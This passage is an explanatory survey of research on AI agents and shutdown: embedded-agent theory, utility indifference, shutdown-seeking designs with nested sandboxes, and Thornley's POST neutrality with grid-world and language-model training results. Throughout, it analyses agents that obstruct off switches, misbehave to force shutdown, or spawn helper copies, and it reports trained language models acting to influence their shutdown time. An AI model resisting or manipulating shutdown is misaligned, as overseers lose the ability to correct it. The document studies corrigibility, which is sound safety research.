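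Ring and Orseau call such an agent mortal because a change to its code can stop it from pursuing its original goal. But its percepts continue, and the infinitely fast device that runs its code is outside the environment and never breaks.

In one example, Ring and Orseau describe a "survival agent" that scores 1 at each step when its original code is intact. Whenever it chooses a certain action, the environment deletes the code for one step and then restores it. They argue that the agent will eventually give up that action forever, even if the action later becomes harmless. The agent doesn't have to infer that losing its code is bad, because its score already measures the loss.

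Ring and Orseau give an ordinary reward-maximiser a "delusion box", which lets it overwrite its own percepts and so give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If its average reward without the box would be r, it starts using the box no later than when its belief that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is about 67% for r = 0.5. From then on, it can lose reward only if something changes its code. Ring and Orseau examine a case with only one possible replacement program, which always sets the reward to 0. They argue that the best agent, which knows its environment from the start, behaves exactly like the survival agent. They only presume that a learning agent would come to behave the same way. They present these results as "statements" with "arguments" instead of theorems with proofs.

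In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) moved the agent's memory into the environment as well. This agent can in principle predict changes to its code and memory, for example that people will install new sensors. Orseau and Ring state that AIXI and AIXItl cannot make such predictions even in principle.

They then removed the outside device, so that the environment itself computes the agent. The value is now

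V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)],

where πₜ is the state of the agent at step t, ρ is a forecast of how the world will develop, u is a score and γₜ is a discount weight. The sum runs over every state the agent might be in next. The designer looks for the initial program, up to some maximum length, with the highest value.

The example takes place in a grid of cells like Conway's Game of Life, where simple rules turn cells on and off. Part of the agent is a pattern called its heart, and the agent scores 1 at each step while the heart is intact and 0 otherwise. Small moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart. Once it is gone for good, every later step scores 0, although no stream of percepts has ended.

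The best initial program keeps the heart intact for as long as possible on average, and in a complicated world it may need to learn about gliders to do so. But the program doesn't have to contain the score or any prediction of its own destruction, since a good enough reflex for dodging gliders would work. The boundary between the agent and its surroundings may disappear as the cells interact, so Orseau and Ring leave open what it means for such an agent to die.

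Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this framework is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, consider it more realistic than the usual separation of agent and environment. But they found that an agent that treats its future versions as ordinary parts of the world can, through faulty reasoning, put off an important task forever because it always trusts a later version to do it.

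### Variants that model the agent's own choices

Reflective AIXI is one of three variants of AIXI that keep more of the original theory. It addresses Soares's objection that no environment in AIXI's mixture can contain a machine running AIXI. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave both the agent and its hypothetical environments access to a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about machines that can also consult it. The robot can then consider a world in which the cabinet runs an agent like itself and a weight destroys the cabinet.

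Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because a program can approximate a suitable oracle in the limit, but they don't report any theorem that the agent would expect its own end. The agent could also consider a hypothesis about an agent like itself without yet considering that its own choices come from that cabinet. Meulemans and colleagues still class reflective AIXI as decoupled from its environment.

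*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own actions. It has a mixture of environments and a mixture of policies, and it gives more weight to policies that better predicted its past actions. It estimates the value of an action by averaging over both mixtures. It therefore assumes that it will later act as its policy mixture predicts, whereas AIXI assumes that it will always choose well.

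This should allow Self-AIXI to learn from tampering even if it assumes the record is accurate. If the robot acts erratically whenever an electrode touches its cabinet, policies that predict erratic behaviour after such contact gain weight. Self-AIXI then assigns a lower value to actions that damage the cabinet. This is only an inference from Catt and colleagues' definition, since they don't study damage. Self-AIXI can predict that it will act badly but not that it will stop acting, because the policies in their definition always produce some action.

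Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI by its own estimate if a certain condition holds. They conjectured that the condition would hold except in exotic cases. Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture by constructing a computable environment and a programming language for measuring complexity for which Self-AIXI never approaches the best behaviour.

Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter introduced in 2025, uses a single mixture for actions and percepts. One hypothesis can therefore describe a world that produces both, including the robot's behaviour under an electrode. The drawback is that the agent's actions affect the weights of its hypotheses about percepts. Suppose one hypothesis gives the robot's actual action a probability of 0.5 at each step and predicts the following percept perfectly, while another gives the action 0.9 and the percept 0.8.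 The joint probabilities are 0.5 and 0.72, so the hypothesis with the worse percept predictions gains weight.

Wyeth and Hutter show that joint AIXI's mixture can predict poorly in an environment where each percept copies the agent's last action, either 0 or 1. A person would soon notice the pattern. But for some action sequences, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture gives to the whole sequence of correct percepts falls toward zero as the sequence grows, while AIXI's ordinary mixture keeps that probability above a fixed positive level. No computer could generate these action sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one.

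Solomonoff normalisation partly solves the problem. With it, the joint mixture learns to predict any deterministic computable environment whose percepts never stop, whatever actions the agent takes. Whether this extends to environments with chance events is an open question. The normalised mixture can still give probability to endless blank percepts, but it gives none to the stream ending, which is a drawback for an agent that might be destroyed.

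Without normalisation, joint AIXI can represent endings, but its planning formula accounts for only some of them. If the weight crushes the cabinet before the next percept arrives, the missing probability contributes zero reward, as in AIXI. The result is different if one last percept arrives and the robot then fails to act. The probability of each later percept is calculated as if the robot had already taken the preceding action, so hypotheses in which it takes no action get zero weight. A 50% chance of this kind of death therefore has no effect on the plan.

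### Universes that contain the agent

Meulemans and colleagues (2025) also use joint predictions, but they solve the problem that an agent's own behaviour may fall outside its hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that includes both the agent and its environment. With a reflective oracle or a similar device of their own, the true universe can be among the hypotheses even though it contains the agent considering them. The agent can represent its own end either as a universe that ends or as one in which it fails to act.

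This framework makes it easier to learn from other machines. A universe with two similar agents needs only one description of their shared design, so its program is shorter and its weight is greater. Saving 20 bits this way makes the weight about a million times greater. Meulemans and colleagues use this to explain how an agent could predict that others like it will act as it does, and cooperate with them. The same saving might help a robot generalise from a crushed twin to itself, but they don't examine that case. They also set aside cases where the environment modifies an agent's policy, which would include the electrode and the anvil.

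Including the agent in its own hypotheses can also make unfounded fears harder to correct. The agent may treat departing from its usual behaviour as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. It then never departs, so it never finds out whether the fear was justified. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any deterministic policy and environment, some initial beliefs make that policy the agent's best choice. That policy could be to leave the weight alone or to tip it onto the cabinet.

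## Can designers choose the value of the end so that an agent accepts being switched off?

Designers can choose the value of the end, but a single fixed value will rarely make an agent indifferent to its off switch, because the value of continuing depends on the agent's history. Suppose switching off the cleaning robot puts it in a death-state worth 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. After one history, in a building with little left to clean, continuing is worth 0.4, so the robot tries to get switched off. After another, in a building full of dirt, continuing is worth 0.9, so it resists being switched off.

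Suppose also that there is an even chance that an engineer will press the switch. The robot can leave the switch alone, obstruct it or try to press it:

| Robot's action | Chance of switch-off | Value if continuing is worth 0.4 | Value if continuing is worth 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstruct the switch | 10% | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| Leave it alone | 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Try to press it | 90% | 0.58 | 0.63 |

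Raising the value of the end to 0.9 would remove the robot's reason to obstruct the switch after the second history, but it would give the robot a stronger reason to press it after the first. The robot is indifferent only when continuing and the end have exactly the same value, which Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls a knife edge. A penalty for interfering allows a small difference between the two values. If the penalty for obstructing or pressing the switch is 0.04, the robot leaves it alone whenever continuing is worth between 0.5 and 0.7.

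Thornley had earlier proved a theorem about agents with these three options. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the theorem leaves out what an agent can learn from a request to shut down. Suppose a robot estimates that continuing is worth 0.9 until an engineer asks it to stop. If it then thinks 0.9 and 0.2 are equally likely, its estimate falls to 0.55, and it prefers the end. This works only if the robot's values make the engineer's worry relevant to it. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, note that one design based on this idea gives the agent the goal of maximising the user's utility, and so seems to require first solving the problem of aligning the agent.

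### Making the end attractive

Designers could make the end better than anything else the agent can get. Martin and colleagues suggested this as a "tripwire", a mechanism that stops a system before it becomes dangerously capable. Tripwires ordinarily need a precise condition for stopping the system, and they doubt that any such condition could withstand a sufficiently intelligent agent. Making all the agent's rewards negative avoids the need for one, because the agent will then end its percept stream as soon as it can (their Theorem 8). If ending the stream is difficult, the agent improves itself only until it is competent enough to destroy itself, and then does so.

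They call the proposal tentative. They write that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge. The end must also not be too easy for the agent to reach. As *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out, an agent that can shut down immediately will do so, and it will then do no work.

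Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson developed the idea in *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025). Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) says they discuss giving the agent access to a shutdown button in exchange for completing tasks, and making sure that dangerous abilities also let it reach the button. Conitzer's own version gives the agent the primary goal of shutting itself down and the secondary goal of being helpful.

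In Conitzer's design, the agent runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are barriers between a program and the rest of the world. The outer one is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weaker and has the shutdown button just beyond it. Designers would provide a separate way out of the inner sandbox for each worrying ability. For example, an agent that gained unrestricted web access could shut itself down at once with a single visit to a certain website. Designers could similarly use puzzles about other people's beliefs to detect an agent that was becoming able to manipulate its users.

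In the best case, a weak agent does useful work because it can't reach the button, and a dangerously strong one switches itself off. Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers would then never create a dangerous agent, but it needs four strong assumptions:

- Every dangerous set of abilities has a weaker version that is already enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an agent at that intermediate level before they build a stronger one.
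- That agent immediately escapes and presses the button.
- The developers then stop building stronger agents.

The last assumption concerns people rather than machines. A company whose agent keeps switching itself off might simply make the inner sandbox stronger.

The main objection is that the agent may do harm to be shut down. Thornley and colleagues warn that it might misbehave on purpose, or do serious damage to make sure nobody could ever turn it back on. If engineers switch off any robot that breaks a window, a robot can break windows to get switched off. Conitzer worries that an agent might blow up the world, delay its shutdown while it changes the world to suit its plan, or first create other AI systems to check that it had really stopped. Rewarding the agent for pressing the shutdown button, whether or not it then stops, doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that kept running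 might gather resources to press the button many more times.

How much an agent will do to reach the end also depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose the robot gets −0.2 for each step of good work, but could force a shutdown by misbehaving for three steps at −1 each. With a discount factor of 0.9, endless work is worth −2 and misbehaving is worth −2.71, so the robot works. With a discount factor of 0.99, the values are −20 and about −2.97, so it misbehaves. A penalty that deters misbehavior at one discount factor may therefore be far too small at a higher one.

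### Compensating the agent for what it loses

A second answer is to let the value of the end change with the agent's history. This is utility indifference, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's that Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Armstrong examined in *Corrigibility* (2015). The designer adds a correction to the agent's score when someone shuts it down:

correction = value of continuing − value of the end

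In the robot's case, the correction is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 after the first history and 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 after the second. The end is then worth 0.4 and 0.9 respectively, the same as continuing. If we replace the 0.6 in the table's calculations with these values, all three actions are worth 0.4 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. The robot no longer gains by obstructing or pressing the switch, and the designers didn't have to find one value that suits every history.

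This resembles bootstrapping at a time limit, where the learner still counts the estimated value of continuing. A related proposal, safe interruptibility, uses learning algorithms whose estimates don't get worse when someone interrupts the agent. Thornley and colleagues cite a 2017 grid-world test in which one such algorithm, Rainbow, allowed shutdown, while another common algorithm, A2C, learned to resist it. They add that safe interruptibility only prevents training from rewarding resistance, so the agent could still learn to resist by generalising wrongly from other experience.

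The main objection to utility indifference is that the agent acts as if shutdown were impossible, so it has no reason to keep the off switch working. Suppose the cable to the robot's switch is fraying and a repair would use up cleaning time worth 0.01. Continuing and the corrected end are each worth 0.9, so the repair would reduce the robot's total to 0.89. The robot also has no reason to avoid carrying a full bucket up the stairs when someone is about to switch it off. If the bucket falls, the value of the end drops, but the correction rises by the same amount.

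Soares and colleagues wanted more than indifference. As Thorstad summarises their conditions, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. Utility indifference can remove an agent's motive to resist being switched off, but it doesn't give the agent a motive to keep the switch working.

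Designers also have to decide when to calculate the correction. Suppose the two histories are equally likely, and continuing is worth 0.9 after the good one and 0.4 after the poor one, for an average of 0.65. If designers fix the value of the corrected end in advance, as the average value of continuing when nobody presses the switch, the robot can gain by arranging for someone to press it only after the poor history. Continuing is then worth 0.9 whenever nobody presses the switch, so the corrected end is also worth 0.9, and the robot's expected total rises from 0.65 to 0.9. If designers instead calculate the correction from the robot's actual history when someone presses the switch, the end is worth only 0.4 after the poor history, and the robot gains nothing by this arrangement.

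### Removing preferences between lives of different length

Elliott Thornley's answer is to design the agent to have no preference between lives of different lengths. Thornley calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, where a trajectory is roughly one possible life of the agent. For example, the agent can prefer a ten-hour life with six clean rooms to a ten-hour life with five, but it has no preference between either of these and any five-hour life.

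By Thornley's definition, an agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Lacking a preference is different from valuing two options equally. If an agent valued a five-hour life and a ten-hour life equally, adding one clean room to the longer life would make the agent prefer it. Under POST, the agent would still choose at random, even if the longer life had a hundred more clean rooms.

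Ordinary numerical values cannot produce this pattern, but Thornley argues that the pattern is familiar. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, and still prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Critics of such incomplete preferences point out that a series of trades can lead some agents to pay for an option they could have had for free. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it.

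Outside a laboratory, an agent chooses between probabilities of different lifespans rather than between certain ones. Thornley proves that POST, together with some further conditions, makes the agent behave like an ordinary maximiser that is certain it can't affect the chance of shutdown at any moment. It will not pay to move probability from one lifespan to another. In one example, an agent has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 3 for its work, and a 35% chance of a later one, with a score of 9. It could raise the chance of the later shutdown to 75%, but the effort would lower the scores to 1 and 7:

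- without the effort, 0.65 × 3 + 0.35 × 9 = 5.10
- with the effort, 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 7 = 5.50

An ordinary maximiser would make the effort, but a neutral agent compares 3 with 1 and 9 with 7, and declines. Unlike an agent with utility indifference, a neutral agent still has a reason to prepare for an early end, because it prefers good work to poor work in a short life.

Thornley expects POST to be easier to train than obedience, because anyone can observe how long an agent ran, while whether it manipulated its user depends on complicated facts about what people want.

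### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds. In their main example, a run lasted four steps, or eight if the agent pressed a button that delayed shutdown. The grid contained coins worth 1, 2 and 3. The agent could reach the coin worth 2 in a short run but needed a long run to reach the coin worth 3.

They grouped 64 runs in the same grid into a series and reduced the reward for lengths that the agent had chosen often. The reward for collecting a coin was

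λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where c is the value of the coin, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, i is the number of the current run, N is how many earlier runs had the same length, and k is the number of possible lengths. They set λ to 0.9. If the first two runs were both long, then in the third run the factor is 0.9 for another long run and 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for a short one. The agent couldn't remember its earlier runs, so it couldn't take turns between the two lengths. The best policy was to choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible.

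Thornley and colleagues measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice between run lengths, which is 1 when both lengths are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. They measured usefulness by the average share of coins the agent collected out of those available in a run of that length. After about 131,000 runs, agents with the new reward scored 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness. Agents with an ordinary reward scored 0.20 and 0.94, and almost always pressed the delay button.

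The reward formula divides by m, which designers would rarely know for a complicated task. In a separate test without this division, neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one coin was worth ten times as much as the other. But 0.5 is a loose standard, since an agent that chooses the same length 89% of the time scores that high.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models. Neural-network agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0 for neutrality on grids they had not seen in training, while those trained with the new reward scored about 0.75. The new reward also raised usefulness on these grids by 11% with one learning algorithm and 17% with another, perhaps because random choices kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

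Cullen and colleagues later found that the order of the answer options had partly driven their first language-model results, so they repeated the experiments with larger models and put the options in random order. The October 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* covers four models with roughly 8 to 20 billion parameters. Each training question described a task and let the model choose a shutdown time and the quality of its work. On new questions of this kind, neutrality was between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary training, and usefulness remained at 0.99 or above.

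The harder test used questions like the one with expected scores of 5.10 and 5.50, which had not appeared in training. The models gave something up to influence the time of shutdown in 86% to 98% of their answers after ordinary training, and in 66% to 93% after the new training, a fall of 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the model. On a second test, where influencing shutdown brought only a small gain, the share fell by 17 to 27 points, to between 45% and 73%. Two models fell below 50%, which suggests that the training did more than make their answers random. But on the main test all four models still gave something up to influence shutdown in at least 66% of their answers, so they were far from neutral.

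### What neutrality costs and what it leaves open

Thorstad's main objection is that neutrality carries a high "safety tax", meaning it makes the agent worse at its work. In Thorstad's example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. A neutral agent presses the button only half the time, however many coins the longer run offers. If a short run gives 1 coin and a long one gives 100, an ordinary agent collects 100 and a neutral one collects 50.5 on average. Both agents get perfect usefulness scores, because the measure compares each run only with others of the same length.

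Thornley and colleagues chose this measure because counting all coins equally would reward a preference for longer lives. They also reply that a deployed agent wouldn't toss a coin over whether to resist shutdown. Its options would carry different chances of each lifespan, and it wouldn't give anything up to change those chances. This would be a drawback wherever staying on was worth some sacrifice. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, for example, a neutral robot might refuse to spend ten minutes recharging, even if this would let it clean for the rest of the day. Designers would have to decide which kinds of stopping the agent should be neutral about.

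Neutrality also doesn't rule out resistance that has no drawback for the agent. The argument that a neutral agent will accept shutdown therefore assumes that resisting always has some drawback, such as taking time from its work, and no benefit that makes up for it in a life of the same length. A neutral robot also wouldn't spend resources to repair a frayed switch cable, a weakness it shares with agents that have utility indifference. And it might create other agents to help with its work if that looked worthwhile for every possible lifespan. In a reply to a reader of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, one author conceded that POST alone doesn't guarantee against this, but expected that exact copies would also be neutral and that the agent wouldn't spend resources to hide them.

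### How far this applies to language-model agents

These results apply only indirectly to language-model agents. Theorems 7 and 8 assume an agent that always chooses the action with the highest value. Training a language model changes how likely it is to produce certain text, but does not guarantee that the model calculates the value of its own future.

The end of a training episode differs from the shutdown of a deployed system. When a model in training finishes an answer or reaches the length limit, it goes on to another problem. A reward of zero after the final token can affect how long its answers are, but the model doesn't learn from it how to value a shutdown. When an operator switches off a deployed agent, there may be no reward signal, in which case the designers have no value to set.

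In the experiments of Cullen and colleagues, a question might offer a shutdown after 50,000 or 100,000 timesteps, but the model wrote only a short answer, and its choice didn't determine when anyone switched it off. Training on such questions can change which options a model chooses, and the improvement on the harder test suggests that some of this change carries over to unfamiliar questions. It is still unknown whether it carries over to an agent with a long task and a real off switch. Cullen and colleagues plan to test more complex agents and environments. Researchers have also built shutdown tests for language-model agents, including *ShutdownMod* (2026).

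Designers can state a goal in a model's instructions, but this doesn't fix the value of the end either. Conitzer points out that a prompt is only one influence on a model's output. A model might be told to shut down quickly, and to pursue a second task only if it can't. If it had learned in training to complete every task it receives, it could postpone its shutdown until it had finished the second task.
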